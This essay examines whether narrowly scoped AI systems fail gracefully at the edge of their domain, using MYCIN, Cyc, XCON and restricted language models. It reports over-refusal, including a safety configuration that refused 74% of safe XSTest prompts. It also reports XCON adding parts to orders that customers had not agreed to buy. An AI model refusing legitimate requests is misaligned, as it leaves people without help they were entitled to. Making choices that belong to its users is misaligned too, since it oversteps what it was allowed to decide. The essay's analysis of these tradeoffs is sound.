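# Do narrowly scoped language models fail gracefully at the edge of their domain?

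## What a narrow scope is and what failing gracefully would mean

A narrowly scoped AI system does one job, such as recommending antibiotics, checking that a computer order includes all the necessary parts, or answering questions about a city's permits. Engineers have built such systems since the 1960s. Part of their appeal is the hope that they are safer, because a program with a small job should make fewer confident errors, meaning wrong answers given without any signal of doubt. Whether it does depends a good deal on what happens at the edge of the job, where users bring cases or questions that nobody planned for.

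The expert system, the older of the two technologies that matter here, consists of rules that people write by hand ("if the patient has these findings, suspect this organism") and a general program that applies them. The Stanford computer scientist Buchanan recounted in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) that a central lesson of the early projects was to keep the rules separate from the program, because specialists have to correct and extend the rules for years. MYCIN, the antibiotic adviser that became the standard example, had about 450 rules.

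A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Nobody writes its rules or lists the subjects it covers, and it will produce a fluent reply to nearly anything. Operators who want a narrow system therefore usually start with a broad one and restrict it. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of customer support bots. These bots draw on the model's general abilities, and a hostile user can push them into output far from customer support.

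There are sensible reasons to keep a program's scope narrow. A specialized program can cover a small subject almost completely. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, estimated that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent performance, and that as many again take a program much of the way to full expertise. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, a review of working projects, attributed the success of these programs largely to their narrow focus. A narrow program is also easier to test, since testers can guess most of what users will ask. It has fewer ways to cause harm as well, since a program that can only name drugs cannot write a phishing email.

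But all of this concerns inputs inside the domain. Buchanan's 1981 list of the state of the art included both "narrow domain of expertise" and "little knowledge of own scope and limitations". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted a similar complaint from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, in *CYC*, a proposal to fix the problem with a huge store of common-sense facts. The problem was called brittleness, meaning a sharp drop in quality, without warning, when the input leaves what the designers planned for. Lenat and Feigenbaum pictured a program's competence as a high plateau that ends in a cliff. Their hypothetical example was a skin-disease program that receives the details of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and diagnoses measles.

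### Four ways of narrowing a system

"Narrow" can refer to at least four restrictions, and they go wrong differently.

An operator can limit the inputs. Most expert systems of the 1980s asked the user short-answer questions and did not accept free-form answers. Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, a chapter on their possible uses aboard a space station, explained that this design was attractive because the program avoids the very hard problem of understanding ordinary English, its designers can predict the form of the answers, and the user supplies the common sense. Such a limit checks only the form of an answer. The car with measles passes because "reddish spots" is a valid reply to a question about spots.

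An expert system's knowledge is easy to limit because the system contains only what people put into it. But Bobrow and colleagues observed that rule bases like MYCIN's, which concentrate sharply on one task, often contain no statement of their own limits. A language model's knowledge is much harder to limit because the model has already absorbed a large share of the public internet. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and retrieval (fetching passages from a document collection and giving them to the model to answer from) both add something to the model, but neither reliably removes its knowledge of other subjects.

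A system's scope can also be narrow in what it can output. MYCIN chose among hypotheses that its vocabulary fixed in advance, and an image classifier for birds can return only the species on its list. A fixed list rules out many bad outputs, but it can also force one. Unless the list includes "none of these", the classifier gives a photograph of an apple the name of a bird.

Finally, an operator can tell the system which requests to serve without changing its inputs, knowledge or outputs. With a language model, this takes only a few lines in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. This is the weakest of the four restrictions because the model keeps all its abilities and only an instruction prevents it from answering out-of-scope queries. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of restriction, found every model it tested unreliable.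 Some designers instead put a separate detector around the model, a technique that *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls scope gating. The detector learns what normal requests look like from in-domain examples alone, and rejects or reroutes the rest.

### Where permission ends and where competence ends

A system's deployment scope is the set of requests its operator intends it to handle. Its competence boundary separates the requests it can answer reliably from those it can't, regardless of the operator's chosen scope.

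Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a language model on its website and instructs it to discuss only non-prescription medicines. A customer asks for the capital of Peru. The question is outside the deployment scope but well inside the competence boundary, and the model would answer it correctly almost every time. Another customer asks whether a cold remedy that went on sale last month is safe to take with a rarely prescribed heart drug. The chain installed the model to answer questions like this, but the model may lack the reliable information it needs to do so.

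In an expert system, the limits of scope and ability tend to lie close together, since a program without rules for a subject has no ability there. In a restricted language model they need not be close, because the operator may set the scope for reasons of cost, law or reputation that have nothing to do with accuracy. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) considers a deployment that should refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering other political questions. The model could presumably write the propaganda quite well, but the operator doesn't want it to.

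Detecting an out-of-scope query requires comparing the request with a description of the system's job, whereas detecting a question beyond the system's competence requires estimating whether its answer is likely to be right. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both under "knowledge limits" and illustrates them with a bird classifier. A picture of an apple is outside the classifier's domain, while a picture of a bird is inside it but can be too blurred for the classifier to name the species with enough confidence.

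NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, recommends that organisations specify a system's scope based on its capability. In this report's terms, that means setting the scope inside the competence boundary. This is good advice but hard to follow with a language model, because the operator first has to find out where that boundary is.

### Graceful failure

A system fails gracefully when it detects that it cannot handle a request, reports this, and gives the user a safe next step. Phillips and colleagues offer sample replies from a bird classifier that meet the first two conditions. The classifier reports that it could find no bird in an image of an apple, and that it found a bird in a blurred photograph but cannot identify it at that image quality. Adding "try a sharper picture" to the second reply would give the user a next step.

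The next step matters a lot in the pharmacy example, though hardly at all in the bird one. "I can't help with that" leaves the customer with no advice about taking the two medicines together, and "don't take either" could be dangerous if the heart drug is essential. A graceful reply would state that the model cannot judge the combination and send the customer to a pharmacist before they take the cold remedy.

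Lenat and Feigenbaum used "graceful" in a different sense, to mean a gradual decline. They wrote that people also reach the end of their expertise, but their performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, then experience with the manufacturer's other products, and finally try hitting it. A large language model arguably has some of this general knowledge already. Yet a gradual decline doesn't help a user who cannot see it, and it may be harder to see than a sudden failure. Anyone can spot the error in a diagnosis of measles for a car, but a slightly wrong answer about drug interactions looks just like a right one.

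A refusal is any case in which a system declines to answer, and an abstention is a refusal due to doubt about the answer. A system shouldn't be judged by its errors alone, because one that refuses everything makes no errors. A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the system should have answered, and legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones are the most likely to be falsely refused. In the experiments of *Safety for Whom?*, the configuration that gave the fewest harmful responses also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones.

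### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

Two numbers describe the bargain. Coverage is the share of requests that a system answers instead of refusing. Selective risk is the error rate among the requests it does answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write them with a function g(x) that equals 1 when the system answers input x and 0 when it declines, and a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

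coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E is the average over all inputs the system receives. Selective risk is the number of wrong answers the system gives divided by the number of answers it gives.

The usual rule sets g(x) to 1, so that the model answers, when the confidence score is at or above a threshold. Otherwise the model replies "don't know". The score need not be a true probability, as long as answers with higher scores are more often right. Raising the threshold then lowers both the risk and the coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong when it answered every time. With a target of at most 2% errors, it answered 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 79%. Operators can also fix the share of cases that must get an answer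 and then find the threshold that delivers it, as in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025).

The method guarantees that the error rate will almost certainly stay below the target, but the proof assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample used to set the threshold. A query outside a narrow system's scope breaks that assumption. The score may happen to be low for the apple, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect that.

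### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 9,000 in-scope queries and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. It answers 3% of the in-scope queries and 40% of the out-of-scope queries wrongly, so if it never refuses, it makes 270 + 400 = 670 errors. The operator then adds a detector that refuses 64% of the out-of-scope queries and, by mistake, 5% of the in-scope ones.

| | Queries | Errors with no refusals | Refused | Answered | Errors with the detector |
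|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 9,000 | 270 | 450 | 8,550 | about 256 |
| Outside | 1,000 | 400 | 640 | 360 | 144 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 | 1,090 | 8,910 | about 400 |

Coverage falls from 100% to 89%, and selective risk from 6.7% to 4.5%. The detector prevents about 270 errors but rejects 450 legitimate queries. It also blocks 384 outside queries that the system would have answered correctly, which is a loss only if the operator wanted them answered.

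The general formula is short:

errors left = (in-scope queries × their error rate × share answered) + (outside queries × their error rate × share answered)

The detector's benefit depends on how many queries come from outside and how often the system gets them wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 queries come from outside, the same detector prevents about 40 errors and turns away 495 legitimate queries, about twelve for each error prevented. If 1,000 queries come from outside again but the system gets only 3% of them wrong, as can happen when an operator confines a capable general model to one topic for business reasons, the detector prevents about 33 errors and still turns away 450 legitimate queries. Selective risk stays at exactly 3%, because refusing by topic improves accuracy only if the system is worse outside the topic than inside it.

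Even a perfect detector of this kind, which would refuse all 1,000 outside queries and no others, would leave 270 wrong answers inside the scope. Reducing that number requires abstaining on doubtful in-scope questions or building a better system. The old argument for specialisation is strongest here, because if concentrating on one job cut the in-scope error rate from 3% to 2%, it would prevent 90 errors without refusing any questions.

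The example is also favorable to the detector because it assumes that the outside queries that get through are no harder than the ones the detector stops. Many of them will probably be near-scope queries, which closely resemble legitimate requests, and the resemblance may mislead the system as well as the detector. If the system got 60% of those 360 queries wrong instead of 40%, the total would be about 470 errors, not 400.

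Accepting 450 false refusals to avoid 270 errors is worthwhile if one error does more than about 1.7 times the harm of one false refusal. That seems likely for drug doses, but perhaps not for a shop's opening hours, where a customer who is refused an answer has to phone instead. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that people can sensibly quantify such harms in many applications, and gave the disengaging of a car's autopilot as an example. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* also warns that false refusals may fall unevenly across topics and groups of people. Even if the average rate is 5%, it could be much higher for customers who phrase their questions in a way the detector has rarely seen.

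## MYCIN and the infections it was not built for

MYCIN, built by a Stanford team in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood, and later for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Physicians often have to start treating these patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work out which organisms were likely or dangerous enough to treat for immediately. The team limited its scope by fixing the questions it could ask, the answers a user could give and the conclusions it could reach, but did not give it a detector for out-of-scope queries.

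*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, reports that MYCIN had 450 rules and about 1,000 facts stored in tables. The program could name 120 organisms as possible causes. Rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence about the patient, and the program reached the others through tables or earlier cultures. A patient rarely needs treatment for more than six organisms, and the chapter estimates that about a billion sets of six are possible. None of these sets includes an option for an organism outside the 120.

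The designers knew they were relying on a closed list. The chapter lists several conditions that make a problem suitable for this kind of program, including a "closed world", meaning a vocabulary that covers the problem and is small enough to write down. Infectious disease meets that condition only roughly, because new pathogens appear and some patients who look infected are not.

### How a consultation ran

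MYCIN used backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the questions that would settle it. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, follows one such search, for the organisms causing a case of meningitis. One rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system. If all four hold, the rule lends some support to *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

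MYCIN has already established the first three conditions, so its next goal is to determine whether the patient is receiving steroids. Under another rule, a patient who is not immunosuppressed is not receiving steroids, and under a further rule, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences) is not immunosuppressed. MYCIN then prompts the physician for whether the patient is a compromised host, and the physician answers no. Without any question about steroids, MYCIN concludes that the patient is not receiving them and discards the original rule.

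A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, which reproduces a 1978 session about a real Stanford patient, has 43 questions. The physician typed single words, numbers or short table entries, and could type UNK for "unknown", WHY to see the rule behind a question, or two question marks to see every answer the program would recognise. The program tolerated small slips, reading "MAEL" as "male" and accepting "7.2 hours" in reply to a question about days.

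The physician could not volunteer information. The designers acknowledged that this irritated users, but argued that it did no logical harm because MYCIN eventually asked every question it considered relevant. That argument holds inside MYCIN's domain but is much weaker outside it, because a question was relevant only if some rule used the answer. A physician who noticed an odd sign that no rule mentioned had no way to enter it, even though it might have been the best evidence that the case didn't belong in MYCIN.

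### What a certainty factor measures

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN's rules carried certainty factors. These run from −1 for "false" through 0 for "uncertain" to +1 for "true", as LIMSWiki, an online reference on laboratory computing, explains. To get the number for a rule, the team asked experts how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. For supporting evidence, *Major Lessons from This Work* gives this approximation in terms of probability, where h is the hypothesis and e the evidence:

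certainty factor ≈ [P(h given e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

The certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the evidence raises a physician's belief in an *E. coli* infection from 20% to 60%, doubt falls by half, from 80% to 40%, and the factor is 0.5.

When two rules support the same organism with factors x and y, the second removes its share of whatever doubt the first has left:

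combined factor = x + y(1 − x)

If a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN first multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. In the typescript, MYCIN was 0.98 certain that the patient's meningitis was bacterial. A rule about infections acquired in hospital supports *E. coli* at 0.75, which becomes 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735, and MYCIN printed 0.74. Another rule applied because the patient had very few white blood cells. Clancey quotes a rule of this description, also with a factor of 0.75 for *E. coli*. Combining the two gives 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.93, the figure MYCIN printed next.

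MYCIN disregarded any conclusion whose certainty factor did not exceed 0.2. Two rules that each support *Streptococcus* at 0.1 combine to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so MYCIN would drop *Streptococcus* from the possible causes. A third rule at 0.1 would raise the total to 0.27 and bring it back. The designers called the cutoff arbitrary. They introduced it to spare the physician questions that could make little difference, but it also kept MYCIN from treating for nearly everything, since a sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease. They sometimes chose the factors for new rules with the cutoff in mind.

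MYCIN uses the cutoff to remove weak candidates from the list of causes, then prescribes for the ones that remain. The cutoff resembles the confidence threshold of a system that can abstain, but it doesn't determine whether MYCIN should withhold an answer.

The factors also could not show that the true cause was missing from the list. Suppose a patient has an organism that nobody has entered into MYCIN and that tends to infect hospital patients with few white blood cells. That case could easily produce the same 43 answers as the one in the typescript. The same rules would then apply, and *E. coli* would again score 0.93. A rule can only change the score of something named in the program, so no rule could lower the 0.93 to account for an unlisted organism that would explain the findings equally well. The factors don't have to add up to a fixed total either, so no remainder represents "some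 other cause". In the typescript, MYCIN selected four organisms to treat at once, and a high score for one did not lower the others' scores.

Low scores across the whole list would have hinted that something was wrong. MYCIN could respond to this in a limited way, because its drug-selection rule required at least one organism in need of treatment. But an unlisted infection usually produces fever, abnormal blood counts and other findings that support something on the list. *Major Lessons from This Work* also warns that if many weak rules apply, they push every hypothesis towards 0.99. Under the combination formula, 21 rules at 0.2 each are enough to reach 0.99.

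Ordinary probabilities alone would not have solved this. A program that divides 100% of its belief among 120 named causes must do so even when the patient's disease is not on the list. Someone would have to add an entry for "other" and estimate what findings it produces, which is hard to do for diseases that nobody has described. MYCIN could still recommend a useful drug after naming the wrong cause. An antibiotic chosen for *E. coli* kills many other bacteria and might well kill the unlisted one, though it would do nothing for a virus.

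### Ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN was very good inside its domain. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared it with human prescribers in a blinded test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases.

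The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on it. They gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. Each prescriber therefore received 80 ratings.

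| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5%, mean 55.5% | 3 to 5 | 2 among the five |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
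| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings out of 80 over the best of the Stanford specialists, so it is safer to say that it was as good as the specialists than that it was better. Everyone's scores were low, partly because experts disagreed so much about these patients. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. Many of the evaluators wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism, which, among other things, protects the patient if the first guess is wrong.

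All ten patients had infectious meningitis, which limits what the study can show about MYCIN at the edge of its domain. A patient whose headache and stiff neck came from bleeding around the brain would not have qualified, so the study could not show whether MYCIN would have prescribed antibiotics for the bleeding. Yu and colleagues mentioned further testing on several hundred cases, but those were also meningitis cases.

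They also offered an explanation of MYCIN's success that accounts for its weakness. Physicians have a maxim that one has to think of a disease to recognise it. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for a single case of tuberculous meningitis, which several of the human prescribers evidently failed to consider. A program can always check for a rare disease once someone has entered it, but it cannot check for one that nobody has entered.

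### What happened at the edge

MYCIN was never used on a hospital ward. The team planned to test it in the hospital but never did, and retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978. Computers that could run the program were expensive, few physicians wanted to type answers to 50 questions, and *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that MYCIN's knowledge was too narrow to justify the cost. By contrast, a computer manufacturer used XCON, a program of the same period, every day to configure its orders. The evidence of how MYCIN behaved outside its domain comes from demonstrations and its designers' descriptions, and some of it comes from people who were trying to make the program fail. Nobody knows how often physicians would have brought it unsuitable cases, or how often it would have got them wrong.

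MYCIN's most graceful known behaviour was its handling of missing information. As Buchanan, a leading member of the MYCIN team, described it, the program tried to infer a missing fact or asked for it, and otherwise made a best guess from what it had. If too many facts were missing, it told the physician that too little was known about the case for reliable conclusions. This was a full abstention, since the program detected the problem and reported it, and the next step (getting more test results) was fairly obvious. But a patient entirely outside MYCIN's domain could still have complete laboratory results, so this check could miss such a case.

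MYCIN responded more crudely to new organisms. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the example of *Legionella*, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. A physician who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This failure was only partly graceful, because MYCIN rejected the unlisted name but did not warn that the whole case might now be beyond its scope. The physician could type UNK and continue to a recommendation that did not account for the new bacterium.

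The safeguard also depended on the physician knowing the organism's name. MYCIN was mainly for patients whose organism nobody had identified yet, and a physician who had not identified *Legionella* could not enter its name for the program to reject.

MYCIN did worse on cholera. McCarthy reported that if a user told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The tetracycline would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera kills through fluid loss, and the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid. MYCIN gave no warning, so this was a confident error, and dangerous for anyone who took the advice as complete.

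Cholera was outside MYCIN's deployment scope, which was blood infections and meningitis. The program still accepted the case because its vocabulary, the nearest thing it had to a scope check, included the bacterium and the site. This check worked for *Legionella*, at least when the physician knew the name, but failed for cholera because the vocabulary covered more than the program could handle competently.

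McCarthy also deliberately told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this. *Major Lessons from This Work* records the episode in a footnote and adds that users without medical training, including one of the book's authors, had run into similar bugs through ignorance.

MYCIN contained a rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Its designers had added it because the program would otherwise look stupid, working through other conditions of a rule about pregnancy before it checked the patient's sex. The rule prevented that, but it did not restrict where a culture could come from, and the program had no general concept of pregnancy from which to derive that a man could not have amniotic fluid. Somebody would have had to foresee that mistake and write another rule.

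In the two more graceful cases, the input had a problem of form, either too many blanks or an unfamiliar name. In the cholera and amniotic fluid cases, every answer was well formed and only its meaning was wrong. The program could correct "MAEL" to "male", but it could not detect that "male" and "amniotic fluid" don't belong together.

The designers' main defence against error, redundancy, could not help here. Several findings and rules pointed to the same conclusion, so MYCIN could lose one or two and still get the answer right. In one test case, a rash-like sign called purpura pointed to meningococcal meningitis, and according to Yu and colleagues, MYCIN would have treated for the disease even if the physician had overlooked the sign. But overlapping rules compensate only for missing findings, not for a missing concept. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, there was no hope at the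 time of smoothly correcting a conceptual scheme that didn't fit the problem, and the team was always tempted to add more rules before reconsidering the scheme.

Clancey found a related gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight but doesn't give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey pointed out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about why it exists. A physician might, for instance, accept stained teeth when no other drug will save the child. MYCIN had no way to identify such exceptions because it lacked the reason for the rule.

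Buchanan, who had just helped show that MYCIN could match Stanford's specialists, acknowledged in 1981 that expert systems had little knowledge of their own scope. He explained that the programs contained few statements of their own assumptions, and so gave little guidance on whether a new problem was suitable for them or where their expertise ended. He added that Socrates counted knowing when not to claim expertise as a mark of wisdom.

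### McCarthy's diagnosis

McCarthy thought that MYCIN lacked common sense. He started with its ontology, his term for the set of things a program can have information about. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It barely included even patients, since the program collected facts about one patient at a time and could not compare two.

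MYCIN's design helps explain the cholera advice. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a section of the same lecture, McCarthy explained that MYCIN's rules went directly from facts about the patient to a recommended treatment. The program did not predict what would happen next, and could not answer a question such as "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" To see what is wrong with the cholera advice, you have to follow two processes at once, the drug killing the bacteria and the patient losing fluid, and notice which finishes first. McCarthy called expressing such knowledge formally a major unsolved problem of AI.

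McCarthy's list went beyond the physical world to include knowledge about who knows what. He suggested that an advanced MYCIN might need to reason that a certain Dr. Smith knows about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine. A program capable of this could suggest a safe next step, the part of graceful failure that MYCIN most clearly lacked.

But McCarthy also conceded that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user has some and understands the program's limitations. A physician who reads "two weeks of tetracycline" will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too, and will look elsewhere for it. On this view, we should judge the physician and the program together, and the pair may fail gracefully even if the program alone does not.

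McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with small computers. Some approved, as long as the program could be kept up to date with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others thought it was unusable outside experiments because it did not know its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion partly reflected programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

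The concession is persuasive for cholera, which any physician would recognise as an emergency, but less so for the cases in which a physician would most want help. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN as a resource for practising physicians with limited experience of particular infections, who are the least able to tell when its advice leaves something out. The concession also implies that a narrow program's safety depends on who uses it. The same program could be tolerable in a specialist's office and dangerous on a home computer.

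A lack of common sense doesn't explain every failure. Common sense would have been enough to catch the amniotic fluid error, and a little medical knowledge the tetracycline error, but neither could have given a program knowledge of *Legionella* before anyone had discovered it. In that situation the program needs to judge how well its own list fits the patient, which a person or program with plenty of common sense may still do badly.

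### Cyc and the attempt to supply common sense

The most ambitious attempt to act on the diagnosis was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Copeland (1997), in *A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, put its initial budget at $50 million and described its goal as a knowledge base containing a significant share of a twentieth-century Westerner's common sense. Lenat planned to have people write this knowledge by hand over ten years, beginning with 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and all the background knowledge needed to understand them.

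Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a program in an unexpected situation needs layers of general knowledge to fall back on, as people have, and a wide store of facts about other subjects from which to draw analogies. MYCIN had neither. Writing all this knowledge again for every narrow program would be wasteful, so they proposed building it once as a shared base for all of them.

The plan was meant to catch many errors like the amniotic fluid one. Porter (1996), introducing Cyc to a mailing list, gave the example of an applicant who claims to be 18 years old and to have held the same job for 20 years. An ordinary expert system checks only that each number is valid. A program built on Cyc should detect the contradiction, because a person can't start work before being born. Similarly, a version of MYCIN built on Cyc could reject the amniotic fluid without a special rule, as long as Cyc contained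 the facts about pregnancy and could connect them.

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the project to see how far it had got. Cyc then held roughly half a million rules. Finney (2001), in a mailing-list discussion of Pratt's report, summarised what he found:

- Cyc had the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink.
- It had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but no connection between hunger and starvation.
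- It could rank the planets by size without having any of their actual sizes.
- It had the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere, but not that the sky is blue.

Pratt had brought a list of questions, but most went unused because they were clearly too hard. *CYC: Building HAL*, a student paper (Stoffer, 2000), quotes some of them. One was how much Tom and Harry differ in height, given the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself. Pratt was polite about the result and wrote that his expectations had been too high.

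This was one visit, and Pratt did not test Cyc as a safety net beneath a medical program, but the result still casts some doubt on the plan. Finney's impression was that everything depended on whether somebody had entered the particular fact. MYCIN had the same problem with the pregnancy rule. Cyc covered far more ground, but an outsider could not predict where its gaps were, while a user of MYCIN at least knew roughly what the program was for.

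When Cyc had the facts, it could apparently combine them very well. Finney cites a 1998 Pentagon exercise in which each team entered 300 pages of technical material into its system and then answered complicated questions about it. According to the company, Cyc scored better than all the other systems put together. Finney sees no conflict with Pratt's findings, because the exercise tested reasoning over material that people had just entered.

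Cyc's errors would also have been different in kind from MYCIN's. Davis (2016) observed in *Evaluating CYC* that nearly all of Cyc's statements were presumably true, since people wrote them by hand, but that it was difficult to measure how much was missing. Stoffer adds, from the company's description, that when Cyc could not interpret an input, it eventually stopped trying and asked the user for help. So Cyc may have failed fairly gracefully as a source of answers.

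Gaps in Cyc's knowledge would have been harder to notice if it had served as a safety net, because it could flag an error only when it had the relevant fact. If nobody had entered into Cyc where amniotic fluid comes from, MYCIN would still have accepted the male patient's culture, and the physician might have trusted the result more because it had passed a common-sense check.

Work on Cyc continued for decades. Liu's essay *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence that the system ever reached general intelligence. Davis reported that AI researchers on the whole regarded it as an elaborate failure and that few outside the company used it. He did not endorse that verdict outright. The company had published very few examples of what Cyc could do, outsiders found it hard to test, and its customers had kept paying for 30 years.

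Language models have since learned much of this everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it fact by fact, and a current model easily answers Pratt's question about Tom and Harry. This makes it possible to test McCarthy's diagnosis, which he could not do in 1984. If narrow programs failed to recognise their limits because they lacked common sense, a narrow system built on a model that has plenty of it should do much better. Lenat and Marcus (2023), however, in *From Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, called the language models of the time brittle too, because developers had trained them to give plausible answers that need not be correct, and proposed combining them with formal reasoning of the kind that Cyc used.

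## XCON and the products it did not know

Unlike MYCIN, XCON spent years in daily use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, used it from January 1980 to work out how to build the computers customers ordered, and people recorded much of what went wrong.

DEC let customers choose their parts with few restrictions, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order only listed the parts, so someone had to check that they would operate together, spot any that were missing, and decide where everything went in the cabinets. Technical editors at DEC did this by hand, and according to Polit, a DEC employee, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), the work had become a bottleneck. DEC had failed three times to automate it with conventional programs before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a program that worked, which he called R1 in his papers and DEC called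 XCON.

### From an order to a set of diagrams

Unlike MYCIN, which reasoned backwards from a goal, XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and keeps applying whichever rule fits them until no rule does. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report, describes the first version that DEC put to use. That version had 772 rules, of which 480 concerned configuration and the rest handled routine tasks such as counting and printing. The rules used a database of 420 parts, with about eight properties for each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support.

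One rule puts a power supply in a cabinet if a module there needs one, there is room, and the order includes a spare. If the first two conditions hold but no spare is left, another rule adds a power supply to the order. When several rules fit, XCON applies the most specific one. An expert who found a mistake could therefore often fix it by adding a rule for the exceptional case, without changing the general rule.

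The report follows an order for a VAX-11/780 computer with 142 components. XCON first broke the bundled items into their components. The customer had asked for eight disk drives of one type, and a "packaged system" on the same order contained two more and a controller to run them. XCON then checked voltages, counted controllers and looked for missing parts. Next it placed the processor and memory in the main cabinets and the circuit boards for the other devices in an expansion cabinet.

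Fitting the boards is the hardest step, because each board needs the right type of slot and enough power, and the boards should follow a preferred sequence. If that sequence doesn't fit, XCON tries looser ones, and if none of those fit, it adds another box to the order. XCON finished the run by assigning connection panels, laying out the floor and choosing cables. The whole run took 1,591 rule applications and about five minutes of computer time.

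XCON printed assembly diagrams for the technicians and a list of its changes. It had added five parts, including a voltage regulator and a backplane (a frame that boards plug into). It had left out two of the ten disk drives because the controller could run only eight, and it noted that a second controller might have been forgotten. This failure was fairly graceful because XCON configured what it could, identified the rest and pointed to the part that would solve the problem.

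XCON handled cables less well. It had no information about the customer's room, so it placed the equipment in a line and estimated distances from that. In one case it assigned a 3-foot cable to a connection it estimated at 27 feet. But it printed both numbers side by side, where a technician could see that they didn't match.

### Missing parts and unforeseen combinations

Customers could order only what DEC sold, so nearly every order fell within XCON's deployment scope, whereas a physician could bring MYCIN a patient with any illness. But orders within XCON's scope could still be beyond its competence. A few hundred parts can combine in far more ways than anyone can list, and the rules covered only the combinations that experts had thought of or that XCON had already got wrong.

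Experts did think of missing parts. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and 127 of XCON's rules dealt with missing prerequisites, mostly by adding them. In July 1980, a factory manager complained about these additions, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), a history of the project. When a factory received an incomplete order, it built what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. XCON's diagrams included parts that nobody had agreed to buy, so the factory couldn't build from them. XCON had detected the problem correctly but then made a choice that belonged to the customer. McDermott and two DEC employees changed XCON to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any part that lacked a prerequisite. The change took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work.

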